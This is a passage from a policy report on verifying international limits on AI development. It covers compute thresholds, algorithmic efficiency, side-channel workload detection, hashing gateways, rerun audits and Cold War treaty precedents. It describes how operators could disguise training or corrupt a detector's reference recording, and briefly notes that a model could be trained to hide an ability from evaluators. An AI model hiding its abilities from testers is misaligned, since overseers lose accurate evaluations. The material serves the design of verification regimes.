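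| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | About 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) |

Others who have reviewed this evidence also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* gives 3 to 60. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Distillation lets other developers reproduce a known capability with much less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance and needed only 3 percent of the compute. But Epoch AI notes that distillation does not let a developer surpass the strongest existing model with the same compute. The faster estimates therefore fit capabilities already reached when an agreement begins, while the slower ones are a better guide to capabilities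 nobody has reached yet.

### Improvement after the main training run

Developers also improve a model after its main training run, for example by fine-tuning it or teaching it to use tools. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the main run. But Epoch AI lists one study in which single improvements of this kind usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have, and another in which early reasoning models gained a factor of about ten on science and mathematics tests.

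Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer uses 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the main run and 10<sup>23</sup> for an improvement that, on some tasks, has the same effect as multiplying the main run's compute by ten. The total stays under the limit, but on those tasks the model performs as if its main run had used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, is meant to close this gap. It would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft also caps further training of existing models at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s would pass that cap in about seven hours. Even 16 H100s, the largest group the draft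 would allow outside monitored buildings, could reach it in about six months at 40 percent of peak speed.

### More computing for each answer

An owner can also improve a trained model's performance by using more compute each time it runs. A reasoning model, for example, writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. On the index that MIRI used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning turned on and 41 with it off. A threshold for training compute does not capture this difference, because both scores come from the same trained model.

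Another technique is to let a model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If the attempts are independent and a program can recognize a correct answer, a model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of solving it within 50 attempts. This works well for code and mathematical proofs, which a machine can check, and less well for problems whose answers are hard to check.

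Limits on the number of chips a state may use to run models would restrict both techniques, but those limits also weaken over time. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to run an open model at a fixed level of performance on science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. A state could therefore do more with the same chips each year without training a larger model.

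### How closely open models follow

A state or criminal group does not need to train a model that it can download. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months. These estimates suggest that a capability confined to a few companies may become available to everyone within a year. However, they come from different methods, so they do not prove that the gap shrank by three quarters, and the later one is now more than a year old.

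An agreement could lengthen the lag, because developers of open models would have to obey the same training limit and would have no new, stronger models to learn from. But they could keep improving existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that two downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Both figures exceed the draft treaty's ceiling, and a treaty cannot recall the copies people have already made.

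### The advantage of having more chips

A common reply to these worries is that efficiency gains help everyone, so a company with a million chips should stay ahead of one with a thousand because it can use the same new method in a much larger training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this with experiments that compare older and newer ways of building language models. The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which most current language models use. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

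According to Tadepalli, the study attributes a 6,930-fold efficiency gain to algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of the largest runs. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more as runs get larger, so a small developer would have gained much less. The evidence for this is limited because the study extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10<sup>18</sup>.

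Even if the finding holds, it is better evidence that a leader will stay ahead than that a compute limit will keep working. A model good enough to help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous when another company has a better one. A ceiling on training would also prevent the leader from using its extra chips in a larger run. Governments would then lose some warning, because the largest developers now usually reach a capability first and show what smaller ones may soon be able to copy.

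The same research offers another reason for hope, because a ceiling on the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress if much of the measured progress came from making runs larger. The historical values of g would then be too high for a world with an agreement. Epoch AI objects that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily. A ceiling would probably slow progress somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

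### The computing that research needs

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so an agreement to limit compute might slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past innovations and estimates how many of them researchers could still have made under various limits. It concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that rival states probably already have enough hardware for current kinds of innovation. However, the catalog could miss some discoveries that required more compute, because companies may have kept them secret.

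Some evidence suggests that large experiments matter. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work in small runs but fail in large ones. Final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research compute, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Tadepalli cites a study in which researchers' labor can easily replace compute if the study counts all research computing, but hardly at all if it counts only experiments close to the size of the largest models.

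An agreement that caps training compute makes large experiments less necessary. Under a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a developer only needs methods that work at that scale, and it can legally test them at almost that size. Methods that would fail in a run a hundred times larger are still useful to it.

Chips can also run AI systems that do some of the research into better algorithms, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this work may be automated relatively early. Tadepalli modeled AI doing a growing share of it while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Progress accelerated without end in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of that happening, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. But it shows that freezing the number of chips would not necessarily keep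 g constant.

### How long a threshold lasts

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a panel of experts that would meet regularly, use broad tests of capability and have the power to change limits quickly. How often it would have to do so depends on the safety margin. If a dangerous capability needs m times as much compute as the agreement allows, the margin is used up after

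T = ln m / ln g years.

| Yearly factor g | Time until a tenfold margin is gone | Time until 10,000 H100s can match today's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30 months | 35 months |
| 3 | 25 months | 29 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 18 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 8 months |

With g between 3 and 6, a tenfold margin lasts 15 to 25 months. The New START treaty took about a year to negotiate and, after its signing in 2010, another ten months to enter into force. If every change to a compute threshold needed a new treaty, the margin could be gone before the change took effect. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the parties adjust the thresholds while the agreement is in force, with approval required from as few governments as possible.

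The safety margin is uncertain because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous model. The panel would also know only about methods that somebody had disclosed. A government with a secret improvement would have good reasons not to disclose it, since doing so would help its rival and might lead to a lower limit for both. If its methods were a year ahead and g was 6, a tenfold margin would have shrunk to less than twofold. Testing each side's strongest permitted models might reveal this, but only if the testers had access to them and could bring out the models' full ability.

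Lowering the threshold also stops working once the forbidden training run fits into a site that nobody can find. If a capability takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, a single site with 10,000 H100s could train it in 100 days about a year and a half from now if g is 6, or nearly two and a half years from now if g is 3. If the capability takes ten times as much compute today, inspectors gain another 15 to 25 months. These times would be shorter if the state used several sites or more efficient chips, and longer if inspectors found most of the hidden chips at the start. Daley therefore defends training compute as a useful near-term warning sign and expects the parties to change what they monitor as the technology develops.

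Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence, to slow algorithmic progress itself. They would check compliance through methods such as interviews and whistleblower protection. Inspectors would then have to find out what researchers were thinking about and testing in small experiments, which is much harder to observe than a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much time such research bans would gain.

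## Checking what a data center is used for without exposing its secrets

A rival can find a data center without knowing what its chips are doing. The same H100s could train a commercial model one month, answer customers' questions the next and then analyze intelligence for the armed forces, without any change to the building. An agreement that limits some of these uses therefore needs evidence from inside the data center that does not reveal the inspected state's models or military plans.

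### What power and network traffic reveal

Training and inference use electricity differently, because only training works backward through the model to correct its weights. Memory speed probably limits each weight update, so the chip briefly draws less power.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had no earlier recordings of.

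Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the others, and it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The best disguise mixed decoy inference with low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on to the model. The software caught this one 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule that looked for the dip in power. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, an operator would need more than three times as many chips to do the same work.

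Chips also report their own power use and temperature, but these readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. An outside sensor avoids this, though someone has to install and guard it.

Neither kind of reading shows what the work is for. A model trained on medical records goes through the same cycle as one trained on targeting reports. Reinforcement learning makes even training and inference harder to tell apart, because much of it consists of generating answers. A site that generated answers for a training run elsewhere would look like one serving customers.

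Some other signals are weaker than they first appear. A cloud company might spot a large training run because one customer is using thousands of chips for many days. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a state is in effect the only customer in its own data centers, so it can break a large job into small, harmless-looking ones. Traffic between chips in the same server may not distinguish training from inference, since both spread work across those chips. Another idea is to let data flow only from the chips that hold a model's early layers to those that hold its later ones. This would obstruct training, which has to send corrections backward, but it would probably require custom networking equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could fool it.

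### Five steps from declaration to evaluation

Because outside signals are ambiguous, most proposals start with a declaration by the operator and then look for ways to check it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the work | The operator's account of each job | A list of jobs and the computing each one used | The operator omits or misdescribes a job |
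| Record it | All traffic into and out of the building | Hashes with the time of each | Data leaves by an unwatched route |
| Compare it with the chips' activity | Declared jobs and sensor readings | Alarms and an estimate of unexplained computing | Someone has corrupted the reference, or the operator understates its efficiency |
| Rerun a sample | Stored data, code and weights for jobs chosen at random | A match or a mismatch | Honest reruns differ slightly, or the sample is too small |
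| Evaluate the model | The weights and a set of tests | An agreed result, such as pass or fail | The tests fail to bring out the model's full ability |

For the recording step, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter, which contains no processor, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. The operator keeps the original data in case the inspectors ask about it later.

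An operator could also hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in the arbitrary numbers that label each connection. The gateway evens out the timing and replaces the numbers with random ones that both sides help generate, so neither side can choose them. Cankaya and colleagues chose this design because no known technique can reliably show that a chip made by a capable adversary is free of hidden functions. With the splitters, neither side has to trust the other's processors. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

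The gateway is meant to stop the results of a forbidden job from leaving by cable. Without it, a large file of weights could leave in minutes. The gateway does not stop an operator from running the job, and guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried out a drive or installed a hidden transmitter.

### Comparing the record with the chips

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested software that learned only from power readings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's software learned from examples of training. On one H200, Kimpson's software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

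The reference recording is the weak point. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, such as idling, the alarm sounds almost constantly and they know something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the check can fail without any sign of trouble. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 windows of permitted work, about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, made the software miss one kind of hidden training completely. The software still caught more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so a test using only ordinary training would not have exposed the problem.

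Inspectors who compare warheads with a reference warhead face a similar difficulty. Inspectors checking chips would probably have to control the software themselves during the recording.

Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than one with a trillion, and did not test an operator who adapts its disguise to the alarm. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. To filter out false alarms, inspectors could react only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. They would not need a sensor on every chip. If hidden training occupied a tenth of the chips, 50 sensors placed at random would have a better than 99 percent chance of covering at least one chip used for it. But the operator can see which power cables have sensors clamped to them, so inspectors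 would have to put dummy sensors on the rest.

The harder case is a site that is allowed to train some models, because hidden training then looks like the declared kind. Inspectors could draw up a balance similar to the one for plutonium:

unexplained computing = computing the chips could have done − computing the declared jobs needed.

Suppose 100,000 H100s train a declared model for 30 days, and the operator says they reach 40 percent of peak speed. If they actually reach 42 percent, the operator gains about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for other work, five times the lowest of the proposed training ceilings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating how efficiently a given job could run as an unsolved research problem.

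### Rerunning a sample

Inspectors can also ask for a job to be rerun. They choose a recorded hash, the operator supplies the data behind it, and a computer in a closed facility repeats the calculation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic the site handles. The same formula applies to missile inspections under New START, but a computer can repeat the check far more often than inspectors can visit a base.

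One false record in a thousand may still be too many. If the false records covered a thousandth of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator would have the equivalent of 100 H100s for undeclared work. Those chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than ten months.

Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult. Chips round off numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the terms, which can change from one run to the next. An honest rerun may therefore produce a slightly different output and a completely different hash. If inspectors accept small differences, an operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to other researchers.

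A training run is one long job, so inspectors would have to check it by repeating parts of it. The operator could save the weights at intervals and record their hashes, and inspectors could repeat the training between two saved points. An hour of training on 100,000 chips would take 100 hours on a shared cluster of 1,000 similar chips, so the intervals would have to be short.

*OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme in which a committee checks randomly chosen intervals after the developer has committed to its records. The scheme does not keep the data private during a dispute, which is when a rival government would most want to look. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a chain of records that nobody can alter afterward, meant to show that a model had no undeclared updates. To check the chain, the verifier needs access to the model and, for some questions, the training data. Developers of open models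 could accept this, but a secretive laboratory or an army could not, unless the check took place somewhere the verifier's staff could not read the data.

Cryptography might make such access unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ideally, checking the proof would also be much faster than running the original calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites research showing that quick checks have limits for some kinds of computation, even when privacy isn't required.

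The proofs also take a long time to produce. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds per query, a service that answered a million queries a day would need about 3,500 machines running continuously to produce the proofs. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the operator commit to a record of each calculation and open only a few randomly chosen parts of it. This takes much less computation, but the assurance is statistical.

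A successful rerun shows that the operator described a job correctly, but not that the agreement allowed it. If a limit concerns what a model can do, someone has to test the model in a place where neither government can copy its weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists transparent infrastructure with secret test content among its best practices. A developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass or to hide an ability, but the inspected state would worry that secret tests were designed to extract something else. Military models would be the hardest to test, because even an accurate score would reveal their abilities to a rival.

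### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* organizes verification methods into six layers. Mauricio Baker of the RAND Corporation wrote it with four colleagues after interviewing 18 experts. The paper covers only rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs that the chips make of their own activity | The closest view of what chips do | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
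| Network taps | Data that chips exchange with each other | Some versions can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with reruns of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Requires sensors and separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Nearly ready to use | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
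| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | One state may be able to do it alone | Hard to prove to others |

Baker and his colleagues think that any one of these layers could verify compliance if states implemented it fully, and that the layers are largely independent. Six independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together miss fewer than 2 percent. However, the network taps and the analog sensors would both depend on trusted clusters to analyze what they collect, so one compromised cluster could defeat both. A government could also assign a forbidden project to a small, loyal team, which would weaken all three personnel-based layers.

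The unsolved problems are mostly in the three technical layers. For example, researchers cannot yet reliably show, from all the data that chips exchanged, that the chips ran only the declared job. They also need tests that detect code and data written to fool a partial rerun, and sealed server cases that reveal tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. It calls for pilot programs, perhaps through voluntary commitments by companies, and for teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. States could start using the personnel-based layers sooner, but it is unclear how well those layers would work.

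### A data center that both sides have checked

Under a design by Harack and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and other institutions, states would install verification hardware with a narrow purpose in ordinary data centers and build a separate data center that both sides had checked. The separate center would carry out the sensitive analysis and release only what the parties had agreed to share. Two suspicious governments can examine a device with one simple function more easily than a general-purpose processor, and they would have to examine a complete computing system only at the separate center.

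The report makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute becomes much more powerful.
- Intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even those secret uses in detail.

Harack and colleagues nevertheless conclude that states, though unable to verify rules on computing in data centers today, could do so within five years if they made a serious effort. They expect verification of AI inside weapons to remain limited even after five years.

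The proposals' assumptions cover most of the problems that weaken a compute threshold, but a verification device can monitor a data center only if someone has found the building. The shared data center would also need processors that both sides trust, and the most advanced AI chips come mainly from American designers. Cankaya's gateway can record the work without a jointly trusted chip, but the facility that reruns the work would still need one.

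### What exists in 2026

In an April 2026 review, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. Those that bear most directly on checking a data center's work are:

| Readiness | Mechanisms | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to use | Cloud companies' records, power metering for whole sites, physical inspections | Site-level power cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing |
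| Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognizing training when an operator tries to hide it, signed reports from commercial chips | Designed for commercial security, not for a treaty |
| Plausible, with no working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proofs of how a developer trained a model, a guard processor in a sealed case | Years of research and slow replacement of older chips |
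| Idea only | Training runs that start only when several governments have approved them with cryptographic keys | No agreed way to handle a government that does not respond |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If companies had started when the review appeared, the controls would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. Algorithmic progress, at any rate researchers have estimated, would erase a tenfold safety margin in a compute threshold long before then. Chinese factories may also be making many more advanced chips by then, and foreign designers cannot build controls into those chips.

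Research on sensors has progressed faster. Ansari noted in April that no published study had measured how often power readings falsely indicate training. By November, Kimpson had published such figures for a single chip. These experiments are laboratory prototypes, and their results may not hold for a cluster of thousands of chips.

The closest commercial product to an on-chip check is confidential computing, which isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys built in at the factory and can sign a report on its own state, which another processor checks. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a particular evaluation had run without showing anyone the model. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and according to Ansari, the version then in use did not support jobs spread across several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that a later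 generation would.

Confidential computing was also designed to guard against a different opponent. Cloud companies use it to keep customers' data separate and to protect it from their own staff and software. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, a similar system that Intel built into its processors. Ansari thinks even a powerful state could not physically alter thousands of chips one at a time. He is more worried about a back door inserted during design or manufacturing, because every chip in a production run would contain it.

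### Baker's argument for preparation

Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that such difficulties are no reason to give up. He compared the main obstacles to checking large-scale AI training with those that nuclear negotiators had overcome, and concluded that preparation could reduce each to a similar level.

The first obstacle Baker considers is secrecy. States would have to disclose where their data centers are, but nearly all states already disclose their nuclear energy plants, and the superpowers even disclosed the bases where they kept nuclear weapons. If engineers develop private and secure ways to inspect chips, the remaining worry is having foreign inspectors or equipment nearby, which states accepted in the nuclear case. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections,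 or less.

The lack of precedents is harder to fix quickly, so he recommends starting with a limited system that states can expand later. International nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

Baker reports that the strongest verification systems for nonproliferation, missile limits and test bans have had no known major failures. This record is encouraging but limited, because the systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating and an undetected violation would not appear in it. His conclusion also depends on comparing the obstacles one at a time. He calls an obstacle manageable if some nuclear system overcame one as great, but a different system may have handled each one, and an AI agreement would face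 them all together. The nuclear precedent for protecting secrets is particularly weak, because nuclear plants are usually separate from a country's other secrets.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Baker treats protecting secrets as a problem that better technology can mostly solve. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains why better technology can also make agreements harder to reach. Technology that lets a state learn more from a distance, without its rival's consent, makes agreements easier because the treaty exposes nothing new. Her main example is small satellites. But when inspectors or instruments have to enter a rival's territory, more powerful instruments can also collect more of the rival's secrets.

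The inspected state needs "demonstrable control", meaning that it can limit what an instrument collects and confirm that the limit works. A fixed camera offers more of this control than a human inspector, who can look around and cannot prove that they have forgotten what they saw. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included people gathering intelligence, and both governments quietly accepted it. An old, well-understood instrument may reassure the inspected state more than an advanced one whose abilities are secret.

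Vaynman expects AI to do badly by this standard. To show that its AI extracts only what the treaty allows from inspection data, the inspecting state would have to reveal how the software works, which it might not fully understand itself. The inspected state would no longer know which harmless-looking details were safe to show. AI can also produce false images and help disguise violations, which increases the need for inspection. Although AI improves surveillance from a distance, Vaynman concludes that it makes agreements less likely overall.

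Daley applies this reasoning to agreements that limit AI and finds a feedback loop. A state that fears exposure restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival is then less certain that the state is complying, so it asks for more access or uses better software to get more from the data it has. Better software makes the first state more fearful, because it has to assume the worst about what its rival could infer from stored data, now or years later. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and start the cycle again.

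Even very limited reports could reveal secrets. A long series of confirmations that a laboratory had followed the rules might show how often it ran experiments. Records of out-of-service chips might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis.

The power sensors illustrate Daley's concern, because an instrument that can expose hidden training may also collect the secrets that the operator wants to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp's software performed almost as well when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a treaty could limit sensors to a slower rate. They did not measure how much a slower recording would still reveal about the model.

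### Filtering out the secrets

Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to make the fact of compliance technically separable from everything else inspectors could learn. The inspected state should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to state in advance what each monitoring method could reveal, and test how much information leaked when inspectors asked many questions or combined the answers with other data.

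The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose meets part of this requirement, because the operator receives a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. A facility that answered 3,200 checks with yes or no would release at most 400 bytes through those answers, far too little to steal the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which may fill a terabyte. But an inspector who was free to choose the questions could learn 3,200 facts about the model, so the parties would have to agree on which questions inspectors may ask.

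Daley says that a study has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it a conjecture that filtering would work across an entire agreement against a hostile state. He expects filtering to slow the feedback loop, because some leakage is unavoidable and the filter itself needs monitoring.

Daley wants joint tests before negotiations, in which experts would try to defeat the proposed methods under assumptions that both sides had accepted. The experts would publish the range of uncertainty but keep the most sensitive methods secret. Baker wants similar preparation and thinks it can reduce secrecy to a problem that states have handled before. Daley thinks that even after such work, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept and whom to trust with ambiguous evidence.

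The filter would also cover only the answers given through the official channel. A government could combine those answers with satellite images and data on staff movements and chip shipments. Daley accepts that safeguards inside a treaty cannot limit what national intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

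## Which agreements are possible at each level of observability

Governments have sometimes accepted limits on weapons without inspectors or any other agreed way of checking each other. If such agreements work, observation helps mutual restraint but is not required for it. Two Cold War treaties, one on biological weapons and one on nuclear weapons in orbit, are test cases.

### Two treaties without inspectors

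The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept this because President Nixon had already renounced the weapons in 1969. His government thought they added little to an arsenal that included nuclear bombs, so American compliance did not depend on Soviet compliance.

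The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its program, running much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Washington suspected otherwise but could not prove it. British and American officials learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

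The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can sign a treaty without being able to observe each other's compliance, and that a state can comply anyway if it does not much want the weapon. Most members have probably complied for that reason. But the superpowers did not restrain each other. The United States gave up its program unilaterally, while the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history.

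Later negotiations to add inspections failed in 2001. Daley attributes this partly to the technology, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. An AI agreement would probably face similar disputes.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has done better. No government has presented public evidence that another has put such a weapon in orbit. The United States relied on its own intelligence to check compliance. Every launch is visible, although a satellite's contents are not. A bomb in orbit also passes over its target only at certain times, costs more than a missile and is harder to control. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, states therefore had so little to gain from cheating that even a modest chance of detection was enough to deter them.

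Even when states could observe a weapon, they still had to decide whether the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit covered it. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile meant to carry a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit of the Earth. American officials saw the tests and decided that they did not break the treaty. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. American intelligence had apparently warned of the satellite years earlier, but the treaty offered no way to act on the warning.

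Seeing a violation is not enough to enforce an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing that would have stopped it. An agreement does require observation when a state wants a weapon and gives it up only because its rival does the same. The United States and China are both in that position with advanced AI.

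### Four arrangements for AI

Even so, proposals for AI differ greatly in how much a rival would have to see.

| Arrangement | What a rival must see | How soon | If it misses a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on behavior | Harmful or dangerous acts and, for some rules, who decided on them | Soon after the act | The harm from that act, and perhaps more like it |
| Declaration of large training runs | Every large run, and whether its owner declared it | Before the run ends | Surprise, much as without an agreement |
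| Halt on dangerous training, with chips in monitored sites | Nearly all large groups of chips, their use, and some research | Before hidden chips can train a forbidden model | The cheater advances while the others stand still |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | A rival's progress toward a decisive capability, and where to attack it | Early enough to attack | The rival may gain a lasting advantage |

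### Limits on behavior

Vaynman and Volpe recommend limits on behavior because they expect limits on possessing military AI to fail. In their 2022 survey for CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth also suggest regulating the observable behavior of AI systems, as one way around the difficulty of inspecting software.

The superpowers made an agreement of this kind in 1972, after their navies had been harassing each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to keep clear of one another and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles. It did not limit the number of ships. Each side could tell at once when the other broke the rules, because its own crews were the victims, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. A similar rule could require uncrewed ships to keep their distance from foreign vessels. The crews of those vessels could check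 compliance without knowing anything about the software controlling the uncrewed ships.

A rival can observe some limits on behavior more easily than a stock of chips, but it can hardly observe others, such as a rule that a human must approve every attack. A missile launched by an officer looks the same as one launched by a program. To tell them apart, inspectors would need records of military decisions, which armies guard closely, and even those records might show only that someone had pressed a button.

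These rules can make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but they also allow a state to keep building more capable AI for a later attack. If the first violation could decide the conflict, detecting it immediately would not help.

### Notice of large training runs

Daley proposes that the United States and China declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute and let each other monitor it. The proposal would not forbid these runs. Laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large clusters would have to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and could ask for access if they did not match.

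A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile. Early-warning satellites detect launches, so each side can easily tell if the other has failed to give notice. An undeclared AI training run, by contrast, could look like ordinary computing, so a rival might miss it.

Daley stresses that the warning has to arrive during training, because once the model exists its owner can copy it. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP takes about 100 days on 290,000 H100s, so a monthly report followed by a two-week investigation would leave eight weeks to respond. A site the size of Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could finish the same run in 26 days, before the first monthly report was due. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a fast procedure for challenges, and escalating penalties, such as additional inspections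 and then a loss of market access.

If the system misses a run, the surprised state is roughly where it would have been without an agreement. It has not given up any development of its own, although it may have prepared less because it trusted the system. A government can therefore accept weaker evidence for this arrangement than for a ban. But the arrangement also protects it less, because a properly declared run may still produce a dangerous model.

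### A halt with chips in monitored sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to observe much more. It would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models, but inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips.

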